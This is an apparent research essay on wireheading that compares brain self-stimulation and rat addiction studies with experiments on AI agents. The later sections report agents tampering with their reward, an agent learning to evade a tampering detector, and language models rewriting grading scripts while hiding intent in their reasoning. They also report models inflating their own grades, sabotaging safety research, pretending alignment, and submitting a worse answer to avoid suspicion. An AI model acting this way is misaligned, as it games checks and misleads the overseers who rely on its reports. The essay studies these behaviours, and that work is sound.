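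*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes the best-known human case, a 48-year-old woman. Doctors had put an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain, and she noticed that it also produced erotic sensations. At the worst times she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She got a sore on the finger that turned the dial, and she often tampered with the device to increase the current. At times she begged for someone to limit her access to it, but each time she soon demanded it back. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the report at length.

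She discovered the effect by feeling it, as a value-guided planner would have to. She also did something very like reward tampering, so a person can come to do this after enough experience. Her pleas suggest that she still had other wants, though they were usually weaker. We can't tell from one patient how often this happens. Mind Hacks mentions a man with Parkinson's disease, described in 2005, who grew fond of the "morphine like" feeling he got from switching his electrode on and off.

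*Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, an early report on two patients, concluded that people will stimulate some regions of their brains at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, argued that dopamine makes rewards attractive but does not produce the enjoyment of them. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009), a later review, separates "liking" a reward, "wanting" it and learning about it. If this is right, a person can want a drug intensely without expecting much pleasure from it. That would not be expected of an agent that chose by forecasting pleasure.

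### Dopamine and the error signal

A rival theory holds that dopamine carries the error in the value estimate, which is the difference r − V in the update rule. Dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when an expected reward does not arrive.

This theory suggests why drugs might be especially dangerous. With an ordinary reward, the error shrinks as the estimate approaches the reward. Suppose a drug acts on dopamine directly and forces an error of at least 1, however high the estimate is. With a step size of 0.3, each dose adds at least 0.3 to the estimate, so an estimate that starts at zero passes 10 within 34 doses. With enough doses, the drug's estimate would exceed that of any natural reward.

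A brain that worked like this would be a value-guided planner that became addicted through its learning rule, without ever forecasting its own reward. The prediction is easy to test by giving an animal with a long history of drug use a choice between the drug and something else.

### Rats that turn down cocaine

In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) gave rats two levers. One delivered cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Each day the rats sampled both levers twice and then made eight choices between them. Of the rats that could get either reward, 94% preferred the saccharin.

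The researchers then tried to reverse the preference. They raised the dose of cocaine sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions. Because cocaine takes about six seconds to act, they also delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds. Finally, they required eight presses for either reward instead of two. The rats kept choosing saccharin.

A history of heavy use made little difference. Eleven rats first had access to cocaine for six hours a day over 18 days, and their intake rose from about 7 to 26 milligrams a day. By the end, they were taking at least 35 injections a day, more than all the doses in the calculation above. When these rats could choose between cocaine and sweet water, none preferred cocaine after ten days. Yet cocaine raises dopamine in the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, far more than sweet water does. The simple theory predicts that rats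 would strongly prefer a drug that forces dopamine up without limit, so some part of the theory is wrong.

*Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* tested how much more rats value sweet water than cocaine. It raised the number of lever presses required for sweet water in steps, up to 16 times the number required for cocaine, to find the point where the rats valued the two options equally.

The finding doesn't extend to every animal or every measure. Lenoir and colleagues cite a study in which all the monkeys chose the highest dose of cocaine over a one-gram sugar pellet. They suggest that the pellet may have been too small or too dry, or that primates may be more susceptible to cocaine. *Sugar addiction*, a review, finds that rodents seem less motivated to work for sucrose than for cocaine or heroin when experimenters measure effort in other ways. A choice between two levers therefore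 shows which reward the animal prefers in that experiment, but only roughly how strongly it wants each.

Rats can also prefer social contact to drugs. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models*, Venniro, Zhang and colleagues (2018) let rats choose between a drug and contact with another rat. The option of social contact stopped the rats from taking the drug, regardless of the drug class, the dose, the rat's sex or its score on a standard addiction scale. This protection weakened when the researchers delayed the contact. *What does a dollar mean to you* (2025), a later paper on treating addiction, adds that it also weakened when the contact came with a punishment. The rats took the drug under these conditions, so they still wanted it.

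The same research produced a result that neither account predicts. *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), a summary from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, reports that researchers measured craving by how often rats pressed for methamphetamine in half an hour. Rats that had lost access to the drug pressed significantly more after 15 and 45 days than after one day. Rats that had given it up for company showed no such rise. Under the simple update rule, an estimate shouldn't climb during weeks without a dose, and a reward maximizer has no obvious reason to raise its forecast either.

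*Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse*, a study from April 2026, looks for competition between social contact and drugs among dopamine neurons in the midbrain. Rats in the study learned to work for time with young rats and came to prefer the place where they had met them. When the rats were able to activate the neurons that had responded to this company, they did so repeatedly, much as Olds's rats had with electrodes. Social contact and electrical stimulation may therefore act on some of the same circuits, which makes it less surprising that rats can choose company over a drug.

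### How many users become dependent

The people most relevant to the dispute are those who have tried a drug, since a value-guided planner could have learned to want it by then. Lopez-Quintero, Pérez de los Cobos and colleagues (2010), in *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence*, estimated from a large US survey how many users become dependent. Drug Policy Facts reproduces their figures:

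| Drug | Dependent within ten years of first use | Dependent at some time in life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nicotine | 15.6% | 67.5% |
| Alcohol | 11.0% | 22.7% |
| Cocaine | 14.8% | 20.9% |
| Cannabis | 5.9% | 8.9% |

About four in five people who use cocaine never become dependent on it, so first-hand experience of a drug is far from sufficient for dependence. Cocaine gives a much more intense high than a cigarette, but nicotine users become dependent at more than three times the rate. A smoker may take many small doses a day for decades, which gives the learned estimate of smoking's value many chances to rise. However, cigarettes are legal and do their harm slowly, so a maximizer that discounted the distant future might well smoke and avoid cocaine.

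The timing of dependence fits gradual learning somewhat better. Among people who eventually become dependent, most cocaine users do so within ten years of first use, but less than a quarter of nicotine users do. However, the survey can't show users' mental processes, and changes in drug availability over a lifetime could also affect the timing.

These percentages cover everyone who ever used the drug, so someone who took cocaine once counts as much as someone who took it every weekend. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues based the cocaine estimate on 2,259 people who had ever used it. *Probability and Correlates of Dependence Among Regular Users* (2016) instead covers people who had used a drug weekly in the past year, because research on this question usually relies on what people remember about their whole lives. Dependence is also a clinical diagnosis, and a person can want a drug more after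 trying it, and keep using it, without meeting the criteria.

### Habit and foresight in the same person

Drug choices show which desires prevail, but not how the brain makes the choice. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a game in which habit and foresight lead to different moves. Seventeen people played it for money, about 200 times each. On each turn, a player chose one of two symbols. Each symbol led to its own colored screen 70% of the time and to the other symbol's screen 30% of the time. The player then made a second choice on that screen, and this choice might pay out. The chances of a payout changed slowly, so players always had something to learn.

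Suppose a player picks symbol A, lands on the screen that usually follows B, and wins money. Plain reinforcement makes A more attractive because the player chose A before winning. A player who uses a model of the game should lean towards B, which leads to that screen more often. If B leads there with probability 0.7 and A with probability 0.3, a win that raises the screen's estimated value by 0.2 raises B's value by 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and A's by only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

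In the best-fitting model of the players' choices, the median player gave 61% of the weight to values learned by reinforcement and 39% to values worked out from a model of the game. Daw and colleagues also scanned the players' brains and found that the error signal in the ventral striatum reflected both kinds of value, in proportions that tended to match those in each player's choices. They had expected the signal to reflect reinforcement alone.

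People therefore fall between the two extremes of planning depth in the dispute between Gwern and Turner. A person can come to value an action more by working out where it leads, without having been rewarded for it before. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* points out that planning did not earn players more in the original game, so the 39% may understate how much people plan when planning does earn them more.

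This weakens the idea that people must always experience something before they value it, but gives little support to the idea that they maximize a reward signal. The players were working out how to get money. The game did not require them to predict their own dopamine, and they could have valued money for what it buys.

### A taste the rats had only found disgusting

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) presents a more serious difficulty for stored values. In an experiment with 12 rats, whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall, a salt solution about three times as strong as seawater went straight into the rat's mouth. Another lever came before sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against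 the opposite wall.

The researchers then gave the rats two injections that made their bodies act as if they were short of salt, a state none of them had ever been in. The next day the salt lever came out but no salt was delivered, and the rats went to the lever at once. They sniffed, gnawed and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't rise, and they still ignored the third lever. Days later, when their salt levels had recovered, much of the old aversion returned.

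The ordinary update rule can't produce this behavior. Suppose the lever's stored value is −1 and the taste is now worth +1. With a step size of 0.3, the stored value would rise to −0.4 after one tasting and to about 0 after two. But the rats approached the lever before tasting anything in their new state, when the stored value should still have been −1.

Robinson and Berridge account for the change with a formula from an earlier paper, *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*:

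Ṽ(s) = r + log κ + γV(s′)

Ṽ(s) is how attractive the cue is now, and r is the value learned from past experience of what the cue predicts. The last term is the value of whatever follows, reduced by the discount factor γ. The factor κ represents the current state of the body and brain. It equals 1 in the state in which the animal learned, so log κ is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. If r is −1 and nothing further follows, a salt shortage that raises κ to 20 makes log κ about 3, so the cue is worth about −1 + 3 = 2. The formula shows how a value could change from negative to positive without new learning, but it doesn't explain how the brain raises κ for salt but not for sugar.

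A reward maximizer could have done the same if it had worked out that salt would now taste good, but these rats had no evidence from which to work that out. Robinson and Berridge also note that in other experiments, salt-deprived rats had to taste salt again before they would perform actions that got it for them. General foresight should have helped in those experiments too, so it seems more likely that innate circuits respond to a cue for saltiness when the body lacks salt.

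Byrnes's model can account for this the same way it explains why a stomach bug spoils the thought of cake. A Thought Assessor predicts a salty taste, and the Steering Subsystem sets a high valence because the body lacks salt. A planner that stores only one number for each option, like the machine in the earlier examples, would fail the test.

The brain chemistry behind this behavior is less certain than the behavior itself. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that dopamine neurons respond differently to the taste of salt depending on whether the animal needs it, but that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, had no effect on the appetite for salt. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* reproduces the switch in appetite with a computer model in which a food's value depends on how far the body is from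 its ideal state. Several mechanisms might therefore explain the behavior.

The experiment is relevant to wireheading because it shows that an agent can suddenly want something that has never rewarded it. Rats probably have an innate circuit for salt because their ancestors sometimes ran short of it, and they have none for electrodes. But a machine has whatever circuits its designers give it. For example, if they built in a strong response to predicting a full battery, a machine running low on power might want an untried hack as soon as it predicted that the hack would fill the battery.

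### The cautious reward maximizer

Many people, including Byrnes, refuse cocaine. The main objection to counting this as evidence against reward maximization is that a cautious reward maximizer might also refuse it, because of the risk of illness, arrest, lost friends and a long period of misery afterwards.

Suppose someone expects the pleasures of cocaine to add 10 units of reward and takes the chance of dependence to be 20.9%, the survey's figure. If dependence would subtract 100 units, the expected total is 10 − 20.9 = −10.9, and a reward maximizer refuses. If it would subtract only 40, the total is 10 − 8.4 = 1.6, and a maximizer accepts. Nobody knows the right numbers for a real person, so a refusal alone is very weak evidence about whether that person maximizes reward.

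Lenoir's rats are better evidence, because concern for health or reputation can't explain why they chose saccharin over cocaine. A defender of reward maximization can still say that saccharin produces more reward than cocaine. Lenoir and colleagues leave this possibility open, since the cells that receive dopamine may respond less and less to the flood that cocaine causes. They also mention that cocaine activates stress pathways. But if "more reward" only means "whatever the rat chose", the defense would fit any choice, so it can't be used to predict one.

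Wanting a drug more after the first dose would be stronger evidence of which kind of agent a person resembles if the dose was exactly as good as the person expected. An informed maximizer would have learned nothing from it and would have no reason to want the drug more. A value-guided planner would want it more, because its learned estimate was lower than its prediction and the dose would raise that estimate. To test this, researchers would have to ask people beforehand how good they expected the drug to be, and most people probably couldn't say accurately.

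Portenoy's patient provides some evidence of this kind. She asked to have the stimulator kept from her and then demanded it back, though she could hardly have learned anything new about it in between. Her reversal looks like a conflict between desires whose strength changed with circumstances. It doesn't rule out a maximizer, though, because a maximizer might do the same if it discounted the future so steeply that its ranking of two plans reversed whenever the reward was close.

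The clearest test of whether people are reward maximizers would be to offer a safe, free, legal and fully reversible electrode to well-informed people who had never used one. A reward maximizer would have no reason to decline, so refusals would be evidence against the idea. Acceptance would be harder to interpret, because a value-guided planner that had learned to like the idea of feeling good might also say yes. People's behavior around cheap and fairly safe pleasures provides some evidence already. They eat rich food largely for the taste, but most don't arrange their lives around it, which fits the weak drive Byrnes describes better than a single-minded pursuit of reward.

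### From brains to machines

Drugs and electrodes have effects besides reward. While the current was on, Portenoy's patient became weak on her left side and her verbal abilities got worse, and her years of compulsive use included periods of almost complete inactivity. Someone in this condition could not secure a power supply or outwit people who might take the device away. Ring and Orseau's agent, by contrast, can still plan while it wireheads. Human addiction may therefore lead us to underestimate what a machine would do after gaining control of its reward.

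Brains also have many innate drives, and the experiments in which animals favored other rewards over drugs appealed to those drives by offering sweetness or company. *What does a dollar mean to you* mentions prairie voles, which form lasting pairs and choose amphetamine less often once they have bonded. It cautions that how strongly such rewards attract people depends on what each person values. A machine might have only one drive, and Byrnes would deliberately remove the others from his button-seeking machine. The closest equivalent in Lenoir and colleagues' experiment is a group of 30 rats whose saccharin lever delivered nothing. By the eleventh day, those rats reliably preferred cocaine.

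## What experiments with artificial agents show

Researchers can give an artificial agent an accurate model of its own reward channel, which they can't do for a rat with an electrode in its brain, and record everything the agent does to that channel. So far they have run such tests on approximations of AIXI, trial-and-error reinforcement learners, and language models. These agents choose their actions in very different ways, so a result for one may not hold for the others.

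### Approximations of AIXI

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, extended the *AIXIjs* grid world, where one tile lets an agent set its later rewards to an enormous number. They listed six things an agent could alter to get more reward and simulated four of them.

| What the agent alters | Example | Simulated? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward signal | It overwrites the number it receives | Yes |
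| Reward function | It makes every state pay the maximum | Yes |
| Observation | It replaces everything it sees with gold | Yes |
| Observation function | It makes every location look like gold | Yes |
| Belief | It edits its memory so that it believes a dirty room is clean | No |
| Belief-updating rule | It makes all evidence count as a sign of a clean room | No |

The agents moved around square grids between 7 and 20 tiles wide. They knew the map, including the location of the special tile, but not the position of a reward dispenser. They planned by sampling possible futures up to a fixed horizon. With a long enough horizon, they consistently wireheaded. Agents with shorter horizons sometimes missed the opportunity, as one would expect, since an agent that looks five moves ahead can't count the reward from a tile eight moves away. Majha and colleagues give no rates, so their results don't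 show how quickly the behavior appears as the horizon grows.

The simulations confirm that an agent with limited computing power can wirehead, as Ring and Orseau predicted an ideal one would. But the programmers wrote reward maximization into the planning rule, so the results can't show whether training would produce an agent that plans this way. Majha and colleagues didn't simulate the two routes to wireheading that matter most for Hibbard's belief-based agents. They consider it unclear whether an agent that updates its beliefs correctly would have any opportunity or reason to corrupt them.

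### A reward made of movable blocks

Ordinary simulators pass the reward straight to the learning algorithm, where the agent can't reach it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removes this protection by storing the reward as the distance between two blocks in the same three-dimensional room as the agent. If the agent moves one block, the next reading is wrong, and if it moves the other, all later readings are wrong.

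Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained several agents on this platform in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). In their main task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first. The researchers recorded tampering if the number read from the blocks ever differed by more than 10 from the number written to them.

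| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, reward stored in blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, reward out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |

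The standard agent went to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. Its tampering rate varied by about 20% between training runs, which is small compared with the gap between 78% and 6%. The agent in the last row learned from the true reward and gained nothing by moving the blocks, so most of its 6% was probably accidental. Kumar and colleagues admit that they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the mechanism working, so they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

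The standard agent has a learned value function but no world-model to plan with. It learned about the blocks by moving them, and its value estimates then rose. Both accounts of wireheading predict this, because a value-guided planner will also pursue a hack once it has experienced the reward. The blocks were in the open, where random exploration could easily move them. Kumar and colleagues point out that tampering may also be easy to reach for agents that choose high-level actions, since one choice can start a long sequence of movements.

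The other agents learn from *approval*, a rating in which a supervisor already accounts for an action's long-term consequences. The agents therefore only have to choose the action with the highest immediate rating. In these experiments, a trained network supplied the ratings. Tampering was less common because the agents had no reason to travel to the blocks, but they still grabbed the blocks when collecting apples brought them close enough.

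*Decoupled approval* removes this remaining incentive by asking about one action while the agent takes another. At each step the agent draws an action a and, independently, a query k from the same policy π. The supervisor rates k, and the rating adjusts the policy's parameters θ:

θ ← θ + α · (δ(s, k) + c) · ∇ log π(k | s)

Here δ(s, k) is the supervisor's honest rating of query k in situation s, and c is the amount tampering adds to it. Because c depends on the action taken, which is independent of k, tampering adds the same average amount to every query's rating.

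Suppose the supervisor rates collecting an apple at 1 and moving a block at 0, but moving the block adds 10 to the rating the agent receives. An agent that gets ratings of its own actions receives 1 for the apple and 10 for the block, so it learns to move the block. With decoupled approval, if half of the agent's actions move the block, the average rating is 1 + 5 = 6 for queries about the apple and 0 + 5 = 5 for queries about the block, so the apple still rates higher by 1.

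The proof assumes that tampering changes the ratings of all queries equally, so it wouldn't cover an agent that persuaded its supervisor to approve of moving blocks in particular. The supervisor must also know the world well enough to judge long-term consequences. Under these conditions, the policy-gradient version tampered no more often than the agent whose reward could not be altered, and it earned nearly as much reward.

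The tampering detector was less successful. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to detect tampering, then penalized the agent and ended the episode whenever the network's estimated probability of tampering exceeded 50%. The detector ended 98% of episodes for a standard agent that hadn't trained against it. But an agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

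### Flawed tasks and altered rewards in language models

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) was an early study of reward tampering in language models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) cites it as one of several studies showing that models rewarded for certain hacks can go on to do worse things.

Later studies use "reward hacking" for behavior that bears very differently on wireheading:

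| What the model does | What it affects | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers | Only its own answer | Exploiting a flawed task |
| Withholds a rating link from an angry customer | Which ratings arrive | Input tampering |
| Edits the file that contains the tests | How answers score | Reward function tampering |

Some hacks are harder to classify. For example, a program that quits before any test runs leaves the tests intact but prevents them from checking it.

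Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues mostly studied flawed tasks. In one of their eight settings, a model has to summarize several articles, but one file is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring code, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary. Another setting, the one with the customer and the rating link, involves input tampering.

Researchers compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The training raised the exploit rate by between 32% and 170%, so a model that had exploited 10% of its opportunities would now exploit between 13% and 27%. The increase averaged 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere. Some of the increase may reflect greater skill, because before the training, the models had trouble getting far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat.

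Other models have altered the scoring itself. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes how OpenAI's o3-mini, with access to the test files during training, learned to rewrite grading scripts. Under stronger optimization pressure, it kept hacking but hid its intentions from its written reasoning. This is reward function tampering, but by Turner's argument, a policy can learn to edit test files without wanting the reward signal.

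### Models that grade themselves

A model that sets its own reward can raise that reward without any planning. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tested this with two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In one condition, the model did a task, graded its own answer from 0 to 1 and received that grade as its reward. In another, it graded itself but the reward came from an external measure of accuracy. The tasks were simple arithmetic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and summarizing news articles in one sentence.

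When Llama graded its own summaries and the grade determined its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while measured accuracy was about 0.05. With external scoring and no self-grading, accuracy was about 0.20. Llama's self-grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't.

The difference between those two figures, 0.37, is the best estimate of how much control of the reward contributed. The accuracy measure compares a summary's wording with a reference text, so even a good summary can score well below 1. A model that gives such a summary the high grade it deserves will then look overconfident.

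*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* calls this behavior wireheading because the model controls the measurement. But the designers had made the self-grade the reward, and the training method, REINFORCE, makes rewarded outputs more likely, so a model could learn to write "1" after every answer without knowing what the number does. The experiment shows that such training inflates grades, but not that the trained model would look for another route to reward if someone took this one away. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can learn both to do the task and to overstate the result.

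### Does reward hacking lead to a wider pursuit of reward?

In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models trained on coding tasks with exploitable tests went on to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research and pretending to share their developers' aims.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated the central result with a larger open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, along with hints about how to cheat. In the runs that learned to hack, almost every final answer was a hack. The models from these runs then scored higher on misalignment tests, while models from runs that never learned to hack did not. In one test, a trading assistant could get a bigger role by framing a colleague for breaking the law.

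Jose and Stastny also told some models during training that hacking was acceptable in this case, a method called *inoculation prompting*. Those models still hacked, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to hack. Jose and Stastny mention that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from such prompts.

If Jose and Stastny's result holds up, what a model learns from a reward depends partly on how it understands the rewarded behavior, so two models that get the same reward for the same hack can develop different dispositions. This fits better with Byrnes's idea that reward raises the value of whatever thought is active at the time than with the idea that training simply instills a desire for reward. The comparison with Byrnes's idea is only an analogy, though, because these models have no separate value function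 to receive the credit. The tests also weren't designed to detect a desire for reward. A model that frames a colleague to get a bigger role may want influence, or may have learned a general habit of behaving badly.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested more directly whether models do what they think the grader rewards. They used invented documents to teach two copies of a model opposite claims about what the grader rewards, and tested the copies on honesty as well as coding style. In the honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded task completion and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

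An early checkpoint of o3 broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a checkpoint from late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, the gap was also small early in training and large later.

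Højmark and colleagues found a similar effect in two models that had learned to edit the test files when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. The average shift towards the grader's preference on a simple choice of coding style was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the hacking version. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so the hacking models seem to have learned something more general than how to edit them.

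*Shallow Beliefs* suggests caution about this method. Jose and Stastny used similar documents to teach a model that reward hacking was acceptable. The model endorsed the idea when questioned, but after it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. A model's stated beliefs may therefore be a poor guide to how such documents have changed it. But Jose and Stastny also found that documents could steer a model when they created a new association instead of overriding an old one. A belief that the grader likes single quotation marks is new in this sense, so the coding-style results may be more reliable than the honesty results. In either case, the documents could explain the growing gap only if they affected late checkpoints differently from early ones.

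### Why studying the scorer is not yet wanting reward

Some models try to find out how their scorer works without being told to. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation in which GPT-5.6 Sol built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In August 2026, the evaluation organization METR reported that AI agents that had attacked a company's systems during an evaluation seemed mainly motivated to understand its scorer.

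An agent can have many reasons to study a scorer. Learner drivers find out what examiners look for because they want to be allowed to drive, and few value the mark itself. A model may study its scorer to work out what an unclear task requires, or because doing so helped in training. It may also try to pass so that developers won't retrain it. The measure used by Højmark and colleagues can't distinguish this motive from wanting approval for its own sake.

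One cited case suggests how mixed these motives can be. A Claude Mythos model got unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. A reward maximizer might do this if it would lose more reward by getting caught than by submitting a worse solution, but a model with a quite different goal might do it too.

An evaluation score usually goes to the people running the evaluation, not to a learning algorithm, so it isn't strictly a reward signal. A model would give better evidence of wanting reward if it gave up other things it seemed to value to get a higher reward signal that no one would ever see or act on.

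### The agent nobody has tested

None of these experiments tests the kind of agent the dispute is mainly about, one that plans with a world-model and judges its plans by a learned value function.

| Agent | Plans with a separate world-model | Chooses by a learned value function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIXI approximations | Yes | No |
| Standard agent in the block experiments | No | Yes |
| Most language models in use | No | No |
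| Byrnes's brain-like planner | Yes | Yes |

Most language models are trained policies. They can write out a plan, and training may have taught them to predict what a grader wants, but when deployed they don't normally use a separate function to evaluate each plan. Whether such a model tampers or refuses to, the result doesn't confirm the theory of ideal reward maximizers or Byrnes's account.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) recommends current-reward-function optimization for agents that plan, but does not test this design. There seems to be no published experiment in which a planner with a learned value function gets its first chance to access its own reward register.

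Researchers could build such a test from the room with the apples. They would put the blocks that store the reward behind a second door and keep it locked while the agent learned its values from collecting apples. Recordings of other agents moving the blocks would train the agent's world-model but not its value function. The researchers would then check that the world-model correctly predicted, say, a total reward of 15 from the apples and 400 from moving the blocks. Finally, they would switch off learning, unlock the door and record what the agent did first.

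Experimenters should run the same world-model with two decision rules. An agent that adds up predicted rewards would compare 400 for moving the blocks with 15 for collecting apples and choose the blocks, which would confirm that the route works. The choice of an agent that relies on its learned value function is harder to predict, because it depends on how that function extends to a situation the agent has never been in. If the function rates moving the blocks at 2, the agent collects apples, even though it correctly predicts the reward of 400. But high readings always accompanied apples during training, so the function may have come to rate high readings themselves as good. If it rates moving the blocks at 100, the agent goes through the door at the first opportunity, even though it has never tried the hack.

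The result could vary with the random numbers at the start of training, so the researchers would need many runs. A third room with equally unfamiliar blocks, unconnected to the reward, would show whether the agent was just drawn to novelty. Blocks that changed a visible reading but sent nothing to the learning algorithm would help show whether the agent wanted the reading or the reward signal. A version of the agent that updated its values from simulated experience, as Dyna does, should come to want the blocks while the door is still locked.

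Finally, the researchers could switch learning back on, make the agent move the blocks, and count the visits needed before it returned by choice. A reward of 400 would be too large for this test because, with a step size of 0.3, one visit would raise an estimate of 0 to 120, far above the estimate of 15 for apples. With a reward of 20, the estimate would exceed 15 on the fourth visit.
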